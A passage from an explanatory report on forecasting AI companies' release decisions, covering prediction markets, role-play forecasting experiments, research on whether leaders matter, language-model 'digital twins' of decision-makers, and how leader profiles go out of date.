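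Sources disagree about whether insiders make long-range prices better or worse. *Mantic Monday* argues that insider trading should only increase accuracy, since it hurts other traders but helps anyone who wants information. Dubach cites the economist Eric Zitzewitz, who thinks these markets need many uninformed traders to function. If those traders leave because insiders keep beating them, less money remains to correct a bad price. Both could be right at different times, with insiders making the price more accurate in the last two days but driving other traders away in the months before. To test whether a profile helps at long range, an analyst could record a profile-based forecast and the market price on the same day, several months before a deadline, and score both afterwards.

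Profiles have a clearer chance to add information on questions that betting markets rarely cover. *Mantic Monday* observes that the big exchanges have few contracts on questions that are distant, conditional or hard to resolve. Questions about the terms of a release are often hard to resolve. After a leak revealed Claude Mythos in March 2026, Polymarket opened a contract on its release, but the rules in Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Mythos released by…?* exclude private access. The contract therefore treated Anthropic's restricted release in April the same as it would have treated shelving the model.

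Kalshi's version had the same gap and also depended on the name. In Solflare's undated listing, *When will Anthropic release Mythos?*, traders put an 87% chance on a public release of "a model called Mythos" before October 2026. Anthropic did put a model of that class on general sale, but called it Fable, and in November it still required verification for Mythos 5.2. A trader could have judged Amodei's intentions correctly and still lost because of the model's name. Orrery lists a rare contract on restricted access, which covered whether at least one partner would get Mythos 5 back, but that question arose only after partners had lost the model.

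A forecaster can separately estimate the chance that some outside organisation will have a new model by a given date and the chance that the public will. If these are 80% and 30%, there is a 50% chance that access will still be restricted on that date. A market may offer a price for public release. To estimate the chance of outside access to an Anthropic model, the forecaster would have to rely on evidence such as Amodei's record of holding models back and releasing something close to them within about a year.

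## Experiments on predicting other people's decisions

A forecaster with a good profile still has to judge what the person will do next. Forecasting researchers Kesten Green of Monash University and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School tested how well people make such judgements. They described real conflicts to experts and students, asked them to pick the most likely decision from a list, and checked the answers against what had happened.

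### A football strike

One of the conflicts was a 1982 pay dispute in American football, in which the players' union demanded 55% of the clubs' gross revenue and threatened to strike. The case description in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) sets out each side's finances and arguments and briefly describes the negotiators. The union's leader, Ed Garvey, spoke off the cuff and gave opponents plenty to quote against him. The owners' negotiator had been through four strikes at an airline. Forecasters had to predict either no strike or a strike of one of three lengths.

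*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) compares forecasts of a negotiation that led to a players' strike lasting much of the regular season. Experts who relied on their own judgement picked the right outcome in 18% of their forecasts, while students who acted out the negotiation reached it 60% of the time.

Green calls the students' method simulated interaction. In the football case, two people played the owners' side and two played the union's. They were instructed to believe firmly in their own side's statements and to treat the other side's as propaganda. Each pair prepared its position, then met the other pair to negotiate. The researchers used the decision from that meeting as the forecast.

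### Results from eight conflicts

The other conflicts included a hostile takeover bid, a New Zealand nurses' pay dispute and a 1975 standoff in which Iraq threatened to bomb a Syrian dam on the Euphrates. The researchers disguised most of the cases and discarded answers from people who recognised a case. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts. Structured analogies is a method of forecasting from similar past cases.

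| Conflict | Guessing | Experts, own judgement | Game theorists | Experts, structured analogies | Students, simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' sit-in | 17 | 10 | 6 | 27 | 29 |
| Takeover bid | 25 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Football pay | 25 | 18 | 29 | 57 | 60 |
| Downgraded job | 25 | 31 | 43 | 36 | 60 |
| Factory investment | 33 | 36 | 22 | 38 | 59 |
| Supermarket deal | 33 | 38 | 23 | 50 | 75 |
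| River water | 33 | 50 | 75 | 92 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 73 | 50 | 57 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 31 | 46 | 62 |

Experts using their own judgement did barely better than guessing. They were specialists in conflict management, industrial relations and similar fields, and they could choose which cases to answer. In a companion paper, *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green and Armstrong (2004) compared them with students, who were right 29% of the time. Experience didn't help either, as experts with less than five years in conflict management were right in 36% of their forecasts and those with more were right in 29%.

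Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked their audiences how accurate each method would be. The median guess among 77 people was 50% for game theorists, who study how opponents respond to one another, and 40% for students in a simulated interaction. But the students were more accurate than the game theorists in all eight conflicts, which would happen only about once in 256 tries if the two methods were equally good.

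A single role-play was still wrong more than a third of the time. Green got better forecasts by running at least ten role-plays of each conflict and taking the most common result, which was correct for seven of the eight conflicts. The most common answer among game theorists was correct for three.

### Imagining the other side and acting it out

People often try to predict others' decisions by imagining themselves in the other person's position, much as an analyst might read a profile of Zuckerberg and ask what he would do about the next Muse model. Green and Armstrong (2009) tested this method in *Role thinking*, using nine conflicts. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year university students to think about each conflict from the parties' points of view before forecasting. The experts were right 31% of the time and the novices 33%, compared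 with 28% for guessing. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

Green and Armstrong argue that role-playing improves forecasts because the parties to a conflict act and react many times and change as they do so, which is too much for one person to work through in their head. A role-play produces those reactions one at a time. The extra time a role-play takes probably isn't the main reason for its advantage, since game theorists who spent longer on a forecast were no more accurate.

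OpenAI's directors made this kind of mistake in 2023, when they fired Sam Altman without foreseeing how employees would respond. They might have anticipated the response if they had first rehearsed the decision with people playing the staff and rival employers.

In one case, researchers used role-plays to estimate a probability. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) describes the case, a negotiation over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley. People using their own judgement put the chance that the contract would be cancelled at 12%, while role-plays gave 42%. The contract was cancelled. The role-plays' Brier score of 0.34 was much better than the 0.77 for judgement (lower is better), but worse than the 0.25 that a guess of 50% would have scored.

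### Forecasting from similar cases

Structured analogies produce less accurate forecasts than simulated interaction but need no actors. The organiser asks each expert to list past situations that resemble the present one, say how each ended, and rate its similarity from 0 to 10. The organiser takes the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast, even if the expert expects a different outcome.

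One expert compared the telecoms company Alltel's bid to buy its smaller rival CenturyTel with three earlier mergers. The expert rated a bank takeover as the closest match, at 8 out of 10. That takeover had gone through at about the price first offered, so the method predicted the same for Alltel. But Alltel bought only CenturyTel's mobile business. The expert had also listed a merger of two facilities, whose outcome did match, but had rated its similarity at only 3.

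The method worked better when experts knew more cases. Forecasts from experts who thought of at least two were 56% accurate, compared with 38% from those who thought of one. When the expert also had direct experience of the closest case, accuracy rose to 60%, though this is based on only 23 forecasts. Experts did worse when they chose an outcome that contradicted the cases they had listed. Of these 22 forecasts, 25% were correct, whereas the rule would have been right in 45%.

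Green and Armstrong retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that shows why the method can help. Kahneman was on a team designing a school curriculum, and its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. He asked a colleague with long experience to think of similar projects. The colleague realised that about 40% of such teams had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. Their project took eight years. The colleague had known all this when he made his first estimate but hadn't used it.

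For release decisions, this procedure means estimating a base rate from a few carefully chosen cases. To predict how Anthropic's pause in general releases will end, a forecaster could ask several people who have worked on launches to list earlier cases. They might name Mythos Preview, the staged release of GPT-2 and the delay to GPT-5.6. The list should include the leader's own past decisions, which a profile would supply, and decisions that other leaders made under similar pressure.

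### How far the results apply to profiles

Eight or nine conflicts are a small sample, and the researchers picked ones they could find information about. Each description was at most two pages long. For most of the conflicts, the researchers wrote the list of possible decisions after the outcome was known, so forecasters didn't have to think of the right answer themselves. In three of the eight cases, most of the independent raters thought no option fully matched what had happened. The options also had no dates, but forecasters of AI releases usually want to know when a release will happen.

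Green and Armstrong also had a stake in the results, since both recommended role-playing as a forecasting method, and most of this evidence comes from their own studies. Armstrong discloses that he saw an early draft of Green's first study and told him the *International Journal of Forecasting* would accept it if he responded reasonably to reviewers' concerns. Armstrong thought the remaining biases in the design favoured game theory, and he called for someone who believed in game theory to repeat the work. The game theorists apparently built no formal models, so the experiments tested their judgement more than game theory itself.

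The most important limitation for profiling is that participants played or judged roles. The football description included a few lines on Garvey's manner, but nobody received a dated record of how he had handled earlier disputes. The results therefore weaken the case for intuition about other people, but they do not directly test a detailed profile. They also show that students can make useful forecasts while knowing very little about the individuals, at least when the parties' interests are clear.

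Researchers could easily test directly whether profiles help. They could give half of the groups a full profile of each person they are playing and the other half only the role, then compare the results. If both halves did equally well, a forecaster could skip the profile and save the months it takes.

Simulated interaction also suits some release decisions better than others. The standoff over Fable 5 involved several parties with opposed aims who kept reacting to one another, much like the conflicts in these experiments. An ordinary launch date depends mainly on when a model passes its tests, which role-playing can't predict. The organisers must also include the right parties. An exercise on Fable 5 with roles only for Anthropic and its competitors would have left out the Commerce Department.

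### Whether it matters who leads a country

A profile can improve a forecast only if leaders differ in ways that affect the outcome. Economists have studied whether national leaders, for whom they have long records, differ in this way. Simply comparing economic growth under different leaders doesn't work well, because a bad economy can bring down a government.

Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem in *Do Leaders Matter?* by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of these deaths had nothing to do with the economy. They found 57 such leaders since the Second World War whose countries had enough data. For each country, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

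Growth fluctuates anyway, so they asked whether it changed more around these deaths than usual. It did. The variance of the changes, a measure of how widely they spread, was 1.312 times what ordinary fluctuations would produce. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. If successive leaders' abilities are unrelated, the effect of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average is:

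√((1.312 − 1) × 6² ÷ 5) = 1.5 percentage points of growth a year

Leaders' effect on economic growth is large. In Mozambique, incomes shrank by 7.7% a year under President Samora Machel, whose visit American analysts prepared for in 1985, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in 1986. The effect was stronger among autocrats, at 2.1 percentage points, and strongest among those without political parties or a legislature to restrain them. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect in democracies.

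By analogy, a profile should be more useful for Zuckerberg or Liang than for a chief executive who needs other people's approval. But a country's growth is a very different outcome from a launch date. Jones and Olken point out that a leader could change many policies without affecting anything as large as the whole economy.

Their result is also less useful to a forecaster than it might seem. Average growth was almost exactly the same after a leader's death as before it, because about as many countries did worse as did better. Neither the leader's age nor time in office predicted whether growth would rise or fall. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically distinguishable from zero. Leaders can matter as a group even when the record doesn't show which ones are good for growth. A forecaster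 with six dated promises from Musk has a similar problem.

### Managers who change firms

Company executives are more like the people who decide on AI releases. Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar (2003) followed about 500 top managers who had each worked for at least two large American firms. If a manager has a personal style, such as a taste for acquisitions or a dislike of debt, it should show up at each firm. A model that accounted for lasting differences between firms and for changes from year to year explained 72% of the variation in return on assets, a measure of profitability. Adding a term for each manager raised this to 77%. Bertrand and Schoar also found that managers had distinct styles in investment, borrowing and acquisitions.

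The main objection is that firms choose their managers. A board that has already decided to expand may hire someone known for buying companies, so the firm's policy would have changed anyway. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce (2013) therefore looked at chief executives who left for reasons outside the board's control, such as death or illness. Company policies did not change unusually much after these departures, but they did after other departures, which suggests that boards pick new leaders partly for their style.

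This objection matters less to a forecaster than to someone who wants to know what causes a company's behaviour. If a board hires a cautious chief executive because it wants caution, the executive's record still helps to predict what the company will do. But the findings suggest that a forecaster should ask why the board chose that executive, and should not assume that an unplanned change of leader will change company policy.

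### How much of the "CEO effect" is chance

Management researchers have also tried to measure the "CEO effect", the share of differences in company performance associated with who is in charge. Harvard D3's *How much do leaders matter?* cites a 2010 estimate of 14% of a company's profitability. It also cites a study in which chief executives credited themselves with 30% of their company's performance, while directors credited them with 40%.

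Chance alone can make a surprisingly large share of the variation in a company's profits seem to depend on its leader. Suppose profits vary at random for 20 years, and four chief executives who have no effect on them run the company for five years each. Some will be luckier than others, so their average profits will differ. With k leaders and N years, the share of variation that seems to depend on the leader is on average (k − 1) ÷ (N − 1), which in this example is 3 ÷ 19, or about 16%.

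Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that much of the published CEO effect was due to this kind of chance. Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that Fitza's statistical method was flawed and that a different model showed an effect well above chance. Fitza answered that most of the effect was chance even with their approach.

Berry and Fowler (2021) tried to settle such disputes in *Leadership or luck?* with a method that works for any kind of leader. They measure how much of the variation in an outcome is associated with who was in charge. Then they shuffle the order of the leaders within each country or company, keeping the length of each leader's tenure the same, and measure again. If leaders make no difference, the association should be no stronger in the real order than in the shuffled ones. Keeping tenures intact matters because a run of good years may otherwise look like the work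 of one good leader.

For national leaders, the real order accounted for 27.5% of the variation in growth, and the shuffled orders accounted for 24.4% on average. Only 3 of 1,000 shuffles accounted for more variation than the real order, so luck and overlapping trends alone are very unlikely to explain the result. The gap of 3.1 points understates any real effect, because the shuffled orders also capture part of it. Using simulations to correct for this, Berry and Fowler estimate that leaders account for about 24% of the variation in growth within countries. One standard deviation in leader quality corresponds to about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, almost exactly what Jones and Olken found.

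The same method showed clear effects for sports coaches but little evidence that chief executives affect how their firms perform. This supports Fitza's side, though the test can detect only differences between leaders. If boards keep choosing people of similar ability, replacing one with another will change little even if the job matters a great deal. A profile would then be of little use, because the person profiled would decide much as the other candidates would.

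The dispute is mainly about company performance, and the answer may be different for release decisions. In 2022 Schulman and Altman probably brought ChatGPT's launch forward by about four months, a change that might not have shown up in an ordinary company's annual profits. The studies of policies such as borrowing and acquisitions are therefore more relevant to forecasting releases. Their evidence for personal style is stronger but still contested. None of these studies measured how much chief executives differ in when they launch products or who they offer them to.

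### Role-playing the future of AI

Some AI forecasters already use role-playing. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit whose director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on governance at OpenAI. It runs tabletop exercises in which 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing the leaders of AI companies, governments and other parties. According to its *About Us* page, the project has run the exercise more than 30 times, and players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

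The exercise begins in an imagined April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen a copy. The organisers start there because they think it is the last point they can forecast with any robustness, and they expect governments to consider extreme measures soon afterwards. In some games, governments leave the leading company in control, and a few games end in a world war. Most end with the development of superintelligence.

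More than a dozen of these exercises, with hundreds of participants, informed *AI 2027*, the project's detailed scenario of how advanced AI might develop. The four authors wrote the scenario themselves and also drew on separate forecasts of AI progress, so it is not a record of what the participants decided.

In *Role Playing*, Armstrong (2001) advises that players should be somewhat similar to the people they represent. These games meet that condition better than the student experiments did, because a researcher at a frontier lab resembles a lab leader more than an undergraduate resembles a football club owner. But the project describes the exercises as a way to inform its thinking and gives no accuracy scores for the players' release decisions. Those decisions would be difficult to score because they depend on a starting point that may never occur. The result of any one game is also weak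 evidence because the games end in such a wide range of ways.

An exercise could produce scorable forecasts if it started from the present and covered a decision with a clear outcome. For example, players could play Anthropic's leaders, its competitors and the US government, and decide when Anthropic will resume general releases of new frontier models. If 12 separate groups played and 9 chose a date before the end of March 2027, the forecast would be a 75% chance that releases resume by then. Gathering 12 groups of experts for four hours each would be expensive, which is one reason to try language models in the same roles.

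## Language models that imitate named decision-makers

Researchers have begun to create "digital twins" by giving language models a real person's record and prompting them to answer or decide as that person would. The model is used to interpret the profile in place of a human forecaster, so its forecasts are easy to repeat and score.

Building and testing one takes five steps:

1. Collect the person's record, such as speeches, votes or survey answers, with a date on each item.
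2. Add a short biography, personality scores or other background.
3. Write a prompt that tells the model whom to play, on what date and in what situation. If the record is too long, software picks out the passages closest to the question.
4. Ask for a decision, usually several times, because the same prompt can produce different answers.
5. Compare the answers with what the person did, and with a simpler forecast.

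Published studies differ most in the last step, and some never compare the twin with the person at all.

### Twins of the Federal Reserve's rate-setters

The Federal Open Market Committee raises, holds or cuts the main American interest rate at eight scheduled meetings a year. It has 19 members, some of whom vote only in certain years. Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, built language-model twins of 17 members. They split 883 speeches, testimonies, press conferences and meeting transcripts into 24,333 short statements of position. Of these, 9,855 came from Jerome Powell, who chaired the committee until May 2026, and only 83 from Jeffrey Schmid of Kansas City. Each twin was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, given the member's official biography and the few statements most relevant to each question.

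The twins resembled their members fairly well. When all of them answered the same 30 questions on monetary policy, a classifier identified which twin had written an answer 48% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The twins also completed real statements, given the opening words. These imitations were hard to detect. A classifier could tell them from the member's own words about 62% of the time, compared with about 58% when both samples were the member's own words.

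To forecast a meeting, Helm and Dassori put current inflation, unemployment and interest rates at the start of every question. They then measured how hawkish each twin's answers were, meaning how far they favoured higher rates. Software turns a text into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting the average list for five dovish statements from the average for five hawkish ones gives a direction, and multiplying a twin's answers by that direction gives its score. An invented example with two numbers instead of 1,024 shows the arithmetic:

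- Direction: (0.9, 0.3) − (0.1, 0.5) = (0.8, −0.2)
- Twin A, with answers at (0.6, 0.4): 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.40
- Twin B, with answers at (0.3, 0.5): 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14

Twin A is the more hawkish. The committee's index is the average of all the twins' scores, and a simple classifier fitted to earlier meetings converts the index into a forecast. The table shows the results for the 32 meetings from 2022 to 2025.

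| Forecasting method | Correct out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last decision | 25 |
| Index from voting members' twins | 23 |
| Index from all twins | 22 |
| Index from the chair's twin alone | 22 |
| Index without the economic figures | 19 |
| Members' relevant statements, without twins | 18 |
| Ask each twin to vote | 17 |
| Taylor rule, a standard formula for setting rates | 17 |
| Classifier using economic figures alone | 16 |
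| Always predict a hold | 15 |

The twins added some predictive information to the economic figures, but they were less accurate than a simple rule that the committee will repeat its last decision, which requires no knowledge of its members. That rule misses every change of course, and there were seven. The index predicted two of them but was wrong in five of the 25 meetings where the committee repeated its last decision. It predicted none of the six cuts.

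Powell's twin alone did as well as all 17 together. This may be because the committee follows its chair, or because the other twins were too similar to add much. Asking a twin how it would vote, the simplest way to use one, gave only two more correct predictions than always predicting a hold.

The index was better at indicating where rates were heading. Its rank correlation with the interest rate was 0.42 at the same meeting and 0.84 eight meetings later. Helm and Dassori call this a lead of about three quarters, although eight meetings normally take a year. The rate rose and fell only a few times in the period, so the length of the lead is uncertain.

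Few committees, if any, are better suited to this method than this one. It meets often and chooses from the same options each time, and its members constantly discuss the question in public. Transcripts of its private meetings come out after five years. A few official statistics cover much of what members respond to.

AI companies make major release decisions less often, choose among more options and have no fixed dates for deciding. The facts that would go at the start of the prompt, such as safety test results and the state of a rival's next model, are mostly secret. Outsiders may not know which people the model should imitate.

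### The same question and new questions

A person's earlier answers can be very useful to a twin. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 play the finance chief of a particular public company on a particular date and predict how that person had rated their optimism about the American economy, from 0 to 100, in a quarterly survey. They compared its predictions with 6,075 real answers from 2002 to 2025, and reran 3,594 of the predictions with different information in the prompt.

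| Information given to the model | Variation in answers explained |
|---|---|
| Company profile, web search or both | About 10% |
| The person's earlier answers | 31% |
| Earlier answers and company profile | 36% |
| All three | 38% |

In the full sample, the figure was 49% for people with more than three earlier answers on record and 10% for people answering for the first time. In the first-time group, answers varied only about a quarter as much from one twin to another as they did between the real people.

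Some of this accuracy comes from habit, since a person who usually answers 60 will probably answer close to 60 again. But the twins' forecasts still helped after Graham and colleagues accounted for the person's answer in the previous quarter. The larger limitation is that the twins predicted opinions, not decisions. They explained only 7% of the variation in answers about the company's own revenue growth, a question closer to a business plan.

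Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much weaker results with far more information about each person. They built twins of members of the American public from answers to more than 500 questions on subjects including personality, economic preferences and reasoning. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. The average correlation between a person's response and the twin's was 0.20, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation in people's responses.

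On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins' accuracy was 0.748. Twins given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, education and political party, scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The long questionnaires improved the correlation from 0.145 to 0.20, but Peng and colleagues suspect that the twins relied mostly on stereotypes.

The two studies' results most likely differ because the finance chiefs were answering a question they had seen before, while Peng's participants faced new ones. The finance chiefs' answers also moved together as the economy changed, and a model can partly infer that movement from the date. Release decisions involve both familiar and new questions. DeepSeek has faced the question of whether to publish a model's weights many times, but Anthropic had hardly faced the question of whether to restrict a model with unusual hacking ability before Mythos Preview,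 so a twin of Amodei would have had to extrapolate.

An earlier study built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported a much higher correlation than Peng and colleagues did, but it calculated the correlation across questions for each person. A twin can score well on that measure by giving the answers most people would give. Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people for each question, so a twin scores well only if it captures how people differ from one another. A forecaster deciding whether a profile of a particular chief executive is worth having needs the correlation across people.

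### Party labels and moral scores

Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, tested language models that imitate named politicians on real decisions. The models cast 27,770 simulated votes on 47 proposals in place of 710 members. Each prompt contained the member's name, age, country, national party and European group, as well as speeches from the debate with the speakers' identities removed.

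The best model had a weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed votes against false alarms, of 0.793, compared with 0.666 for always predicting the majority vote. National party was the most useful fact in the prompt. Replacing the short list of facts with a summary of the member's Wikipedia article lowered the score slightly, to 0.779. The model almost never predicted an abstention and did worst on parties at either end of the political spectrum.

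When Kreutner and colleagues prompted the model without a persona, it voted for 43 of the 47 proposals. A model imitating an AI executive might also have a default lean, towards caution for example, that doesn't come from the executive. The strength of party labels also suggests that a forecaster should test how well a company's name and business model predict its decisions before adding anything about its leader.

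Only one of these studies concerns chief executives. In *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026), Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues collected interviews, news articles and annual reports for 181 heads of drug and biotechnology companies. Software scored each executive's language on five moral themes: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In a trial covering 25 of the executives, language models imitated each one using these scores and basic biographical facts. The models' questionnaire answers matched the scores moderately well on four of the five themes. The match was worse when the models were also given the executives' own words.

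That trial shows mainly that a model can follow instructions, because the researchers compared the twins' answers with scores already in the prompt. They then gave all 181 twins six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several and compared the answers with those of 307 ordinary people from an earlier experiment. The twins put less weight on avoiding harm than those people did. Garzon-Vico and colleagues see this as a realistic trait of senior managers, but it could just as well be an error in the model. No real executive answered the dilemmas, and the study did not test the twins against any decision the executives had made.

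### When the model has already seen the outcome

A test on past decisions is fair only if the outcome is missing from both the model's training data and the record in the prompt. Otherwise the model may be repeating the outcome instead of forecasting it, a problem researchers call leakage.

GPT-4o mini's training data ends in late 2023, so it covers about half of the 32 Federal Reserve meetings, including every one at which the committee raised rates. On the later meetings, the index did no better than always predicting a hold. It could not have done better even without leakage, because the committee only held or cut rates in that period and the index never predicted cuts. The later meetings therefore can't show how much the model remembered.

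The record can also leak information that outside forecasters would not have had at the time. Helm and Dassori let the twins use each transcript only from its publication date, five years after the meeting. When they used the meeting date instead, the twins could read members' private remarks before any outsider could, and accuracy rose from 69% to 75%.

Kreutner and colleagues reduced the risk of leakage by choosing a main model whose training data ended before the first vote. For Graham and colleagues, the risk was limited because individual finance chiefs' answers have never been public. Their model could still have known how the economy turned out, so they instructed it to ignore anything after the survey date. They checked early 2020 and found that the twins' optimism did not fall just before the pandemic, which suggests that the instruction worked in that quarter. They acknowledge that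 they can't rule out indirect leakage elsewhere.

Leakage would be severe in a test on famous AI releases. The training data of a 2026 model includes many accounts of ChatGPT's launch and Altman's dismissal. If the model plays Altman in October 2022 and decides to release a chatbot, that is no evidence that it could have predicted the launch.

### The CIA's virtual leaders

The best-known language models that imitate decision-makers belong to the CIA, which has written conventional profiles of foreign leaders for decades. The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a tool that the agency had developed over the previous two years to let analysts talk to virtual presidents and prime ministers. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, praised how quickly and cheaply the agency had deployed it.

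No accuracy figure for the tool seems to be public, and praise for its speed and cost is not evidence of accuracy. Nover notes in *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* that the agency did not disclose the underlying technology, whether contractors had helped, or how it protected the conversations. In April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis described plans for AI "coworkers" that would help analysts with basic tasks but not think for them, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

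Even a virtual leader that forecasts badly could help an analyst find old statements quickly or practise for a meeting. But a convincing conversation may lead the analyst to trust its predictions, even though a model can sound like a leader without deciding as that leader would.

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a language-model twin of one of the researchers from ten years of personal messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with both the twin and a human friend imitating the researcher, and they picked the twin as the real researcher in 7 of 10 rounds. Ten rounds are too few to distinguish that result from chance, and they tested only conversation.

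Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, tested judgement separately. They built AI twins of 710 people from recordings of their video calls with strangers, then had pairs of twins talk and asked each twin how much it liked the other. The real people had also met and answered that question. The twins' conversations carried some information about how well a pair would get on, but the twins correctly identified which person had liked the other more in only 53–54% of pairs, about chance. Training the twins to talk more like the people they imitated did not help, and in a second, exploratory round it made the predictions worse.

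The Federal Reserve twins had the same weakness. Their sentences were hard to tell from the members' own, but their votes were poor forecasts.

A twin of a public figure may also reproduce that person's public image. It is built mostly from what the leader chose to say in public, and the model's training data adds what journalists and critics have written. A twin of Zuckerberg built from his 2024 letter would probably have argued for releasing Muse Spark's weights, which Meta kept closed. These sources lack the leader's private reasoning. Central bank transcripts eventually reveal some of that reasoning for central bankers, and the CIA may have access to intercepted conversations or reports from spies, but analysts of AI companies have to rely on leaks, former staff and the occasional lawsuit.

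### Testing a twin of an AI executive

None of these studies tests a twin of an AI executive on release decisions. A forecaster could easily run such a test by asking the twin questions whose answers nobody knows yet, such as when Anthropic will resume general releases of new frontier models.

As with role-playing groups, the most informative test would compare prompts with and without a profile. One prompt would name Amodei and include his dated record, and another would describe Anthropic's finances, rivals and recent launches but refer to him only as "the chief executive". The test would need many questions, and one company makes only a few major release decisions a year, so it would have to cover several companies or run for years.

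Running the twin more often can't make up for a shortage of decisions. Twelve runs of one twin all use the same model and prompt, unlike twelve role-playing groups, which consist of different people. In the European Parliament study, the models gave the same vote in all three runs 87% of the time, but many of those votes were wrong. Even if a twin of Amodei chose the same date in all twelve runs, the probability of that date could still be well below 100%.

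## How fast knowledge of a decision-maker goes out of date, and how it is kept current

A profile helps a forecaster, human or language model, only while it is accurate. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares considered Demis Hassabis the least bad lab leader for a government to rely on, because they had seen him keep his word. In August 2026 Hassabis handed daily control of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu and became its chairman, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Yudkowsky and Soares may still be right about his character, but their judgement is now much less useful for predicting what DeepMind will release.

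### Five causes of decay

Profiles of leaders in AI and government have failed in five ways:

- The person leaves. John Schulman, who picked the date of ChatGPT's launch, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024.
- The decision moves to someone else. The US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline three days after Anthropic launched it.
- The person's beliefs change. Vladimir Putin's measured beliefs grew more hostile over the years, while many Western leaders went on treating him as manageable, as Thiers writes for RUSI.
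- Circumstances change what the same beliefs recommend. Liang Wenfeng still wanted to build artificial general intelligence, but rivals' spending pushed him to take outside money.
- The person learns to manage what observers see. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many AI executives express fears in private that they tone down for the press (Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*).

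Outsiders usually hear about a resignation or a government order within days, but they can miss a change of belief for years. Managed appearances are the hardest failure to detect, because a leader who always gives the same careful answer looks consistent. Coxon's claim rests on private conversations that nobody else can check. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct about the labs, so at least one senior researcher was willing to voice such worries openly.

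### How long statements lasted

The table shows how long some statements and assurances held before the same company or government made a decision that went against them.

| Statement or assurance | Made | Contrary decision | Time it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's executive order: no mandatory licensing of AI models | 2 June 2026 | Commerce Department demands a licence for Fable 5, 12 June 2026 | 10 days |
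| Anthropic: it will pause only if rivals verifiably do | June 2026 | It delays training and pauses general releases alone, November 2026 | 6 months |
| Amodei, as some listeners understood him: Anthropic won't push the frontier | October 2022 | Claude 3, March 2024 | 16 months |
| Zuckerberg: open source is the way forward | July 2024 | Muse Spark, closed, April 2026 | 21 months |
| DeepSeek: no plans to raise money | July 2024 | First outside funding round, June 2026 | 23 months |
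| Anthropic: it will stop training if it can't ensure safety | September 2023 | It drops the commitment, February 2026 | 29 months |
| Liang: DeepSeek will not switch to closed models | July 2024 | None by early December 2026 | 28 months so far |

Some of these rows are debatable. Anthropic's defenders don't accept that Claude 3 broke an assurance, and a six-week delay is a mild pause. The table over-represents broken statements, as does the list of promised launch dates. The times are upper limits, since a company may have decided months before it announced anything.

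Names and short-term plans went out of date faster than most of these statements. Altman's plan to shelve OpenAI's chatbot in autumn 2022 lasted only weeks, and Palazzolo had to redo her list of OpenAI's important researchers after six weeks. Facts about who controls a company lasted longer. Zuckerberg and Liang have been in charge throughout, and Altman has run OpenAI since before ChatGPT, apart from a few days in 2023.

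Decision-making habits lasted longest. Amodei's habit of temporarily holding back some models has lasted from GPT-2 in 2019 to Mythos Preview in 2026, across two companies.

### Turnover at AI companies and in government

Large companies don't change their chief executives often. Each year from 2016 to 2025, between 10% and 13% of S&P 500 companies appointed a new one, according to PwC's *Today's CEOs* (2026). The average tenure in the wider S&P 1500 is 8.5 years, though nearly 40% of American chief executives who left in 2025 did so within their first five years, according to Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026). The median tenure of those who left large American companies in 2025 was 6.2 years, according to Chen's *H2 2025 Equilar CEO Tracker* (2026). Such averages can change a lot in a year. Worldwide, chief executives who left in the first half of 2026 had served 9.0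 years on average, compared with 6.6 for those who left a year earlier, according to O'Kelley and Combe's *Global CEO Turnover Index*.

No comparable rate seems to exist for senior staff at frontier labs, and the nearest figures cover employees of all ranks. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, checked how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same company two years later (TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*).

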